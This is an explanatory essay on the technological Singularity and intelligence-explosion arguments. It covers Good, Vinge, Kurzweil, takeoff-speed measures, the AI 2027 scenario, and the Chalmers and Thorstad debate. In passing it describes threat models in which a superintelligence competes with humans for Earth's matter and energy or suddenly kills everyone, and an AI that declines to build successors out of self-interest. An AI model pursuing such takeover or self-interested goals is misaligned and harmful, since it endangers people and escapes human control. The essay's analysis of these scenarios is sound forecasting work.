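# Fast and Slow Takeoff: The Intelligence Explosion, Its Resource Limits and the Contest for Earth

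## What the Singularity and the intelligence explosion are

The technological Singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast, or so strange, that people can no longer use past experience to predict what comes next. Most people who use the word today expect artificial intelligence to bring it about. In the best-known version, AI reaches the level of a good human researcher, takes over the work of improving AI, and gets better at that work with each improvement. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. If it carries AI from about human level to far beyond it at an accelerating pace, that is an intelligence explosion. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. The takeoff is the passage from about human level to superintelligence, and people have argued for decades about how long it would last.

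The term "singularity" has long since spread beyond the small circles that first used it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders reported the remark in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026) and added that the term has no agreed measurable threshold. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a package titled "Welcome to the Singularity", collects opinions on machine morality, brain implants and machine consciousness but does not define the term.

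### From an obituary to a forecast

*John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician, brought the word "singularity" into this discussion. It recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it is uncertain how much of the thought was von Neumann's own. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every possible value instead of climbing steadily to infinity. It is not known whether Ulam meant the term so strictly.

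Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made machines part of the idea of the Singularity. He said in a 2001 interview, which appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he used the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Omni*, he compared it to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. He also complained that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

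Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) presented the idea in the form in which most people encountered it. It describes the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by the creation of intelligence greater than human. Vinge listed four ways this might happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could do so together, people and machines could become very closely linked, or biological methods could improve the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds there would be no Singularity, only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

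The idea of an intelligence explosion originated separately, in the work of the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate such a machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that stage there would be "an explosive development in science", by which Good meant far faster scientific progress than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

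*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives a widely quoted definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors often omit this condition when they repeat the passage. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

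### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s people were using "the Singularity" for all of this at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI writer who helped found what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that this blended different ideas into "Singularity paste" and separated them into three schools of thought: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

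Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up over history because technology supplies the tools for making more technology. On this view, people who judge by the last few decades expect too little of the next few. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its start. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defined the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, as people merge with their technology. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that his date for an AI that can do everything a human can is 2029, and his date for the Singularity is 2045.

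Accelerating change does not require a superhuman mind. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Human engineers did all of this, and a forecaster could have made a reasonable guess at the later figures from the earlier ones. If the whole future followed this pattern, the claim of accelerating change would be true, but there would be no intelligence explosion and no horizon beyond which we could not predict.

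Vinge's idea of an event horizon concerns what people can know. To predict a chess program's moves, a person would have to play as well as the program does. Likewise, to predict what a superhuman mind will do, a person would have to be as intelligent as that mind. This limit on prediction does not depend on accelerating progress or an intelligence explosion. If a laboratory built one machine much cleverer than any human after a century of steady research, and neither the machine nor anyone else ever found a way to build a cleverer one, still nobody could have foreseen the machine's inventions and arguments.

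Good's explosion can also stand by itself. Imagine decades in which AI hardly improves, and then a discovery that lets one system redesign itself to a superhuman level within a year. No smooth historical curve would have pointed to that year. Prediction might survive it, too. A player who faces a much stronger chess program cannot name its next move but can safely bet on who will win, and people who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve could foresee a good deal of the outcome in the same way. (Knowing that is a large assumption, of course.)

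In their modest forms the three ideas support one another, as Yudkowsky noted, but their strong forms tend to conflict. Extending today's curve for computer chips to the year 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not disturb the curve, which contradicts Good, and that people can foresee what happens after such minds arrive, which contradicts Vinge. Kurzweil rejects Vinge's horizon because he thinks humans have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after the Singularity. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term in the literature, including the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of the popular sense. The main groups it identifies are the same three ideas. Of these, only the intelligence explosion describes a mechanism that could be checked against how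 AI research works.

### How developers make and improve an AI model

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Good guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". To train a model, developers start from more or less random numbers, have the network predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and after each error shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes, and inference compute is the amount needed to run the finished model.

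AI researchers also use chips to run experiments, and this "experiment compute" matters a great deal for the intelligence explosion. Theory gives researchers only rough guidance about which changes to a training method will help, so they have to try them. To test a new way of arranging the network or selecting the text, they train small models with and without the change and compare the two. They then repeat the promising cases at larger scale, because some gains vanish as models grow. An AI that took over the research would need experiment compute as much as the humans did, unless it could guess the results.

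Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that models need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach some level and this year's need 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory also uses three times as much compute as last year, its effective compute has risen twelvefold, and its new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on twelve times last year's compute. This multiplication is a simplification, because some methods help large models more than small ones, so no single efficiency figure fits every scale.

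Effective compute describes the inputs to a model. Researchers compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models get nearly everything on a benchmark right, it can no longer distinguish between them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts old and new models on the same scale even though no single test could distinguish them all. ECI points have no natural unit, so a model at 160 is not twice as intelligent as one at 80, and a steady rise in points does not by itself prove that underlying ability is rising steadily.

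AI could help improve itself at several points in this process. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. It expects automation to reach software first, where the delay is training a new model, and chip production last, where the delay is building a factory.

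### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A feedback loop can make a quantity grow in very different ways. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads on a lake that double every few days. The lake's owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the water, and returns a few weeks later to find the lake covered and the fish dead. The pads doubled at the same rate throughout, but seven doublings multiplied them by 128. An exponential curve has no point at which explosive growth begins. Kurzweil calls such a point the "knee of the curve", but its position depends on the scale of the graph.

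In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time that the last one took. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year with one that takes a year to double the first time, six months the second time, three months the third time, and so on.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Time if exponential | Time if hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 year | 1 year |
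| 2 | 4 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 8 | 3 years | 1.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 years | 17 hours short of 2 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 years | 1 minute short of 2 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into the two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Even if each doubling took nine tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many would still fit into ten years.

Sandberg gives the simplest equation that covers both cases:

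dX/dt = g·X^φ

X is the quantity that grows, for example the stock of technical knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly the present stock helps to produce more. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the last. With φ = 1 that factor is 1, and growth is exponential. With φ = 2 it is one half, as in the table, and a φ of only 1.15 gives the case of nine tenths. With φ = 0.5 each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last, so X grows without end but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. A modest difference in φ can therefore determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, and much of the dispute about takeoff is over whether φ is above or below 1 for AI research.

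Infinite growth is a property of the equation, and no real quantity will ever become infinite. Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible. Some economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, but they use the term to classify equations. In a model of world population by the economist Michael Kremer, more people invent more technology and better technology feeds more people, so population grows in proportion to its own square. That is the case φ = 2. Actual population growth departed from this hyperbolic pattern in the 1970s, while population was still far from infinite. An equation of this kind can describe a stretch of history well and then stop applying, and the date at which it reaches infinity is at most a sign that something else must take over before then. Kurzweil's curve has no such date, because it is exponential, or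 at most an exponential whose rate itself grows exponentially, and both stay finite forever.

### The chain of claims

The pessimistic view of the Singularity combines four claims. First, AI will eventually do the research that produces better AI. Second, each round of improvement will bring the next one sooner, so progress will accelerate. Third, the limits on computing, energy and materials are far enough away for a superintelligence to emerge before growth stops. Fourth, that superintelligence will compete with humans for the Earth's matter and energy.

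The last claim does not follow from the others, and the two men who did most to launch the idea disagreed about that claim. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge, who quoted Good at length, replied that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

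## What counts as a fast or a slow takeoff

Two people can expect the same events on the same dates and still disagree about whether the takeoff will be fast, because one may be judging speed by the growth of AI's abilities and the other by AI's effect on the economy or the pace of research.

### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic measure of takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. The research group AI Impacts lists his categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three weeks would fall between fast and moderate. A bigger difficulty is deciding when AI has reached each level. Computers beat the best humans at chess decades before they could write a passable essay, so there may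 be no single day on which AI reaches "human level".

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the change and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough chips to run the AI in place of every human who does those tasks. Davidson admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20 per cent, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output of about $100 trillion, because about half of that output pays for human labour.

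Davidson's best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, and then less than a year to reach superintelligence. The length of the takeoff in this forecast therefore depends on which of the two periods is counted.

### The economic test

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise every takeoff in a growing economy would count as slow, because output that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 2^(1/4) − 1, or about 19 per cent a year, while doubling in one requires 100 per cent. Christiano added a companion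 test, in which an eight-year doubling (9 per cent a year) comes before a two-year doubling (41 per cent a year).

"Slow" here means only that growth passes through intermediate rates as it accelerates. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even the slow scenario includes four years of growth at about six times the present rate. Nearly all of economic history was slow by this standard, including the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some number of years before it had completed a doubling over four times that number. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

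*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays near 100, while AI output starts at about 1 and triples every year. Total output then grows by about 2.5 per cent in the first year, 7 in the second, 20 in the third, 50 in the fourth and 100 in the fifth. If human output also grows a little, total output doubles within the first four years, and the takeoff counts as slow. It would count as fast if AI output grew much faster than threefold a year. But even the economy with tripling AI output fails the companion test, because when total output first begins to double within two years, it has grown by less than half over the previous eight.

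### Years of progress in one year

Forethought's 2025 work on the intelligence explosion counts how many years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, happen in one calendar year. A count of ten means that AI improves as much in a year as it would otherwise have in a decade. This measure doesn't require deciding when AI reaches human level, and it can describe an acceleration that has barely begun.

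Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, applies the same idea to physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, using the average pace of the last twenty years as the baseline. Cotra compares views of what would happen if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving its own software, while physical technology hardly speeds up. Then, within months, weeks or even days, it produces inventions that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical work of making chips before the feedback becomes strong, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff. They think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

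The two counts can differ widely. A laboratory might make ten years' worth of AI progress in one year, while battery research advances by only one year's worth.

### Automation, acceleration and infinity

None of these measures requires a particular cause. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish three conditions that people often run together when they talk about AI improving itself:

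- **Automatability:** AI can make technological improvements by itself that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still employ the humans, for example because regulation requires it.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration:** progress in AI keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed.
- **Explosion to infinity:** AI capabilities become infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic equation.

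Automatability does not guarantee acceleration, because improvements may become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory and each model is twice as productive a researcher as the one before. If each improvement is also three times as hard to find as the last, it takes one and a half times as long, so progress slows down. Acceleration can also begin before full automation, because its definition holds the number of human researchers constant but does not require it to be zero.

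Acceleration does not guarantee that capability will ever become infinite. Suppose AI capability grows by 50 per cent one year, 80 the next and 95 the year after, approaching 100 per cent but never exceeding it. The growth rate rises forever, but capability never more than doubles in a year and is finite on every date. In most cases, acceleration would probably stop. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for instance, improving the program can at most double how well it uses the chip.

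Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at optimising algorithms, where it can quickly check whether a change helped, but not at most of the work in the economy. Research would then advance rapidly while GDP barely changed.

### Jumps and concentration

Christiano's essay opens by contrasting a breakthrough in a small group with a continuous acceleration across the economy. This contrast combines three questions whose answers don't have to match this pairing: how long the takeoff lasts, whether progress jumps, and how many people and firms take part.

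*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new mode of growth, which appears as a jump in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. Growth can be extremely fast and still be smooth. The hyperbolic example in the previous section completes twenty doublings in just under two years without a jump. AI could also jump in capability in 2030, make no progress for twenty years and then jump again, which would be a slow but discontinuous takeoff. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats speed and continuity as separate questions, but it also calls exponential growth slow and hyperbolic growth fast. Those labels can mislead, because for many years an exponential that doubles every week will grow far faster than a hyperbola whose first doubling takes a century.

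In Bostrom's picture, the rate of progress jumps when AI reaches about human level, and again when AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares this with a smooth curve that is just as steep once AI is superhuman. On the smooth curve, weaker AI already speeds up research somewhat, so superintelligence arrives earlier, if the technical problem is equally hard either way. People often call this smooth path "slow takeoff". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that outsiders will think the phrase means advanced AI is a long way off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

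The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine how concentrated AI capabilities become. If rival laboratories copied every advance within a week, several of them would still be level after a takeoff of a few months. One company could also keep its lead through a takeoff that lasted decades. But a faster takeoff does make concentration more likely. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology if the takeoff were fast enough. That might give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over everyone else combined.

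### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a takeoff month by month. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the takeoff's speed. They first guessed how long human researchers alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software research at each milestone and shortened the times accordingly.

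| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed-up of research | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times | – |

The superhuman coder matches a company's best engineer at the programming for AI research and works thirty times as fast. The company can use 5 per cent of its compute to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this makes coding about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for them to run. The superhuman AI researcher can also choose the experiments.

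These dates come from a story, and the forecast behind them is much less certain. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence would be April 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The estimates of how long humans alone would take are also medians, and the coder has a 15 per cent chance of being a superhuman researcher from the start. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast depends heavily on intuitive judgement, and they have since published a revised model.

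### Four trajectories compared

Three invented trajectories, alongside AI 2027, show how far the measures diverge.

In a quiet takeoff, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in one year, then from human level to superintelligence in two more years. AI advances as much each year as it previously did in ten, but regulation and slow adoption keep world economic growth at 3 per cent.

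In a long boom, growth rises gradually to 30 per cent and stays there for a decade. AI research continues at its old pace. Over those ten years, AI spreads from 20 per cent of tasks to all of them but does not become superintelligent.

In a laboratory jump, AI takes five years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to being able to do all of them, with little effect on economic growth. Then one laboratory finds a method that makes its system superintelligent in three days, a gain that would have taken thirty years at the earlier pace.

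| Trajectory | Human level to superintelligence | Four-year doubling before one-year doubling? | 20% to 100% of tasks | Years of earlier AI progress in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet climb | Moderate: 2 years | Fast, if output then doubles within a year | 1 year | 10 |
| Long boom | No superintelligence yet | Slow | 10 years | 1 |
| Laboratory jump | Fast: 3 days | Fast, if output then doubles within a year | 5 years | At least 30 |
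| AI 2027 | Moderate: 4 to 9 months | Fast, if output doubles within a year soon afterwards | Perhaps 1 to 2 years | Over 100 |

The last figure for AI 2027 counts years of software research by humans with a fixed supply of chips. A year of actual AI progress also includes the effect of more chips, so the units are not quite the same. The scenario's place in the other columns depends on which AI counts as human-level and when AI can first do a fifth of cognitive tasks.

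Christiano's economic test puts a two-year climb and a three-day jump in the same class, and it gives no result for either until output starts to change. It counts the long boom as slow, although output doubles every 2.6 years and ends the decade nearly fourteen times as large. By Davidson's measure, the laboratory jump takes five years, which hides its most dangerous three days. Bostrom's interval is the measure to use for how long people would have to react to human-level AI, while a finance ministry that wants to know whether the economy will give any warning needs Christiano's test.

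### The dispute over GDP

Christiano used output as an indicator of other large effects, including military power. Yudkowsky disagreed, and they argued about it online on 14 September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* introduces the conversation as "soft takeoff" against "hard takeoff".

In the future Yudkowsky thought most likely, world output keeps growing by about 5 per cent a year, never reaching 30 per cent, let alone 3,000, until an AI suddenly kills everyone. If the AI's later use of the solar system counted as output, this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, and Yudkowsky was happy to argue for that result. But no statistic would have shown it coming. He thought laws and bureaucracy now limit output more than a lack of cleverness does. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if the company then waits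 years for permission to sell it. So AI could become powerful enough to end the world before weaker AIs had much effect on the economy.

Christiano replied that AI could still raise output in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that it was unlikely every country would prevent this. He argued that if AI could end the world out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. He instead expected the value of AI to grow steadily in many industries. He also suggested measures that do not rely on GDP, such as how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to measure but was not convinced that it had anything important to do with the danger.

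GDP can also understate large differences in technology. Suppose statisticians measure output with a fixed basket of goods, and AI makes half the basket, by cost, ten times cheaper while the price of the other half stays the same. The basket now costs 55 per cent of what it did, so the same money buys about 1.8 times as much. If AI made the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the same money would still buy only about twice as much. Davidson, too, preferred to count tasks because bottlenecks might delay or limit AI's effect on GDP, though he conceded that growth is much easier to measure.

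Christiano proposed a test that could be settled sooner, based on whether the world economy grows by 10 per cent in a year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but said his own view did not rule it out. Rapid growth would therefore favour Christiano's view without refuting Yudkowsky's. Ordinary growth is compatible with both views for now, and would count heavily against Christiano's only if it continued until superintelligence was very close.

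## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

A dispute over how to measure a takeoff matters only if there is some reason to expect one. The usual reason is Good's inference from 1965. Set out in steps, with the assumptions it needs, it runs like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition is better than any human at designing machines.
2. A gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.
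3. Nothing stops the machines from using this ability.
4. So machine intelligence will rise far beyond human intelligence.

Good did not mention proportional gains, but without them the inference supports only one round of improvement. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself. But the second machine may be only slightly better, and no more able than the first to design a third.

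### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the missing premise explicitly. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon" within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if the takeoff were slow by Bostrom's measure.

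Chalmers argues that AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who have foresight, ought to manage it much faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that a machine could behave intelligently without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by counting only behaviour, since a machine that produced superhuman science would transform the world whether or not it understood the science.

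For Chalmers, the step from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not make the children geniuses. Similarly, a more exact simulation of a human brain would be no cleverer than the brain. Machine learning does look extendible, since developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. An opponent would have to hold that humans are already at a peak of possible intelligence, or that human design ability happens to reach its limit exactly at human-level systems. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

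Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ with a stricter version of Good's inference. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by a certain ratio, and every system can design a successor that exceeds it by the same ratio, the sequence will eventually pass any finite level of intelligence. With a ratio of 1.1, it takes 49 generations to gain a factor of a hundred. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

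If the thesis fails, the sequence can stall early. In one of his examples, a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then one of 2.5 per cent, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, which is too small to count as an explosion.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this sort may be the most serious obstacle within AI itself, but he expects the thesis to hold well past the human level. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among humans lead to large differences in what they design, as between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance. He adds that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, a large increase in the machines' speed would produce some of the same effects. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 symposium contributions on his article,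 he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

The philosopher David Thorstad later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that the case for an explosion rests on growth assumptions with too little support, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the reasons for scepticism. The comparison with Turing is weak evidence because it covers only the narrow range between two humans, and because Turing had mathematical training and engineers to work with as well as an exceptional brain.

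According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware gave only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

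These figures are evidence against an explosion driven by hardware alone, but weaker evidence against one driven by better methods. Whether progress is "linear" also depends on the scale. Chess players usually measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a straight line in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument has the same weakness. If it works for one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, for which it fails. An intelligence explosion depends on how much an abler system speeds up the next round of research, which neither transistor counts nor Elo points measure.

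Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the specific claim that an intelligence explosion will cause a discontinuity in human history. Someone who accepts all his objections can still expect machines to overtake humans gradually.

### What could stop capable machines

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so might a shortage of energy or money. People might also ban the research, or an AI+ might realise that a cleverer successor was not in its interest. Chalmers thought that a lack of will, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely kind of defeater. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the government would not impose one, because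 a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

An ability that improves itself may also fail to improve other abilities. Programming skill might grow enormously without a matching gain in the ability to make peace or be happy. Chalmers's partial answer is that very good designers could build systems with abilities they lacked themselves.

The AI researcher François Chollet made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing, and the tools and knowledge that a civilisation has accumulated, as well as a brain. On this view, a better brain in unchanged circumstances would soon be limited by them.

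Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a related argument about prediction, which is part of most intelligent work. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called a prior, and revises these probabilities as data arrive. It can improve by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better priors, or getting better data. But its calculations can at best be exact, and its hardware limits their speed. It has no intelligent way to pick better priors, because anything it learned from evidence would count as data. To get better data, it has to interact with the world. Benthall concludes that a machine could not set off an intelligence explosion merely by rewriting itself.

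But a ceiling prevents an explosion only if it is close, and Benthall does not estimate how far away it is. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks there is a great deal of room above the human level, given that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A real system could also draw on more than its own program by renting computers, reading, and ordering experiments. The environmental objection is more convincing as a claim about time, because improvement that requires data from the world can go no faster than the data arrive. In AI research, most of the data come from experiments run on chips, which may take hours or weeks, whereas a drug trial takes years.

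### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's main question is how much thinking ability an AI would gain by using its existing ability to improve itself. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and introduces it by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9, then 100 neutrons produce 90, those produce 81, and so on, until the reaction dies out after a total of about 1,000 neutrons. If k is 1.1, the number of neutrons keeps growing until something intervenes.

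The first pile to sustain a reaction, at the University of Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products, and the reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between rounds therefore matters as much as the return on each round. An AI that improves itself by rewriting its software is like the prompt reaction, and one that has to wait for a new chip factory is like the delayed one. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from this analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

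He describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1, because each further gain takes exponentially more effort than the last. For example, suppose the return on effort is its base-10 logarithm. A million units of effort then yield 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to only 6.0000026. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up a world economy that is already growing. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a long debate about takeoff. Yudkowsky himself expects k to be far above 1 and the rounds to be short, which would produce an intelligence explosion.

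Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of the hominids, humans and their extinct relatives, whose brains grew roughly fourfold over about five million years. Natural selection had no foresight and used much the same method throughout, yet the fossils do not suggest that each improvement in intelligence took ten times as long as the one before. Natural selection improved the brains through steady outside pressure. If the brains had been improving themselves, he argues, each success would have sped up the search for the next, and progress would have accelerated sharply.

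He also draws an argument from the energy that brains use, which in humans is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with fewer cells. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and spend the energy elsewhere, for instance on the immune system. But hominid brains grew, so extra thinking must have remained worth its cost. (People may likewise spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient, because each unit of money now buys more light.)

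This evidence has two gaps. Bigger brains helped hominids survive and reproduce, but we cannot infer from this how much a cleverer mind would help with designing minds. Part of the human advantage may also be a one-time gain. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but they also have language and writing, which let billions of people pool what they learn. If humans have already crossed a threshold by becoming able to accumulate knowledge, machines cannot gain as much by crossing it again.

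Yudkowsky answers that humans may be barely across this threshold, since they can only pass on skills slowly through speech and practice, while machines could copy skills directly. He concedes that the first step across might bring most of the benefit. He also accepts that evolution and engineering almost certainly face different difficulties, but he expects engineering to be easier because engineers can plan. For example, evolution has very rarely produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate stages aren't useful. The fossils make a rapid collapse of returns less likely, but they don't provide a value of k for AI research.

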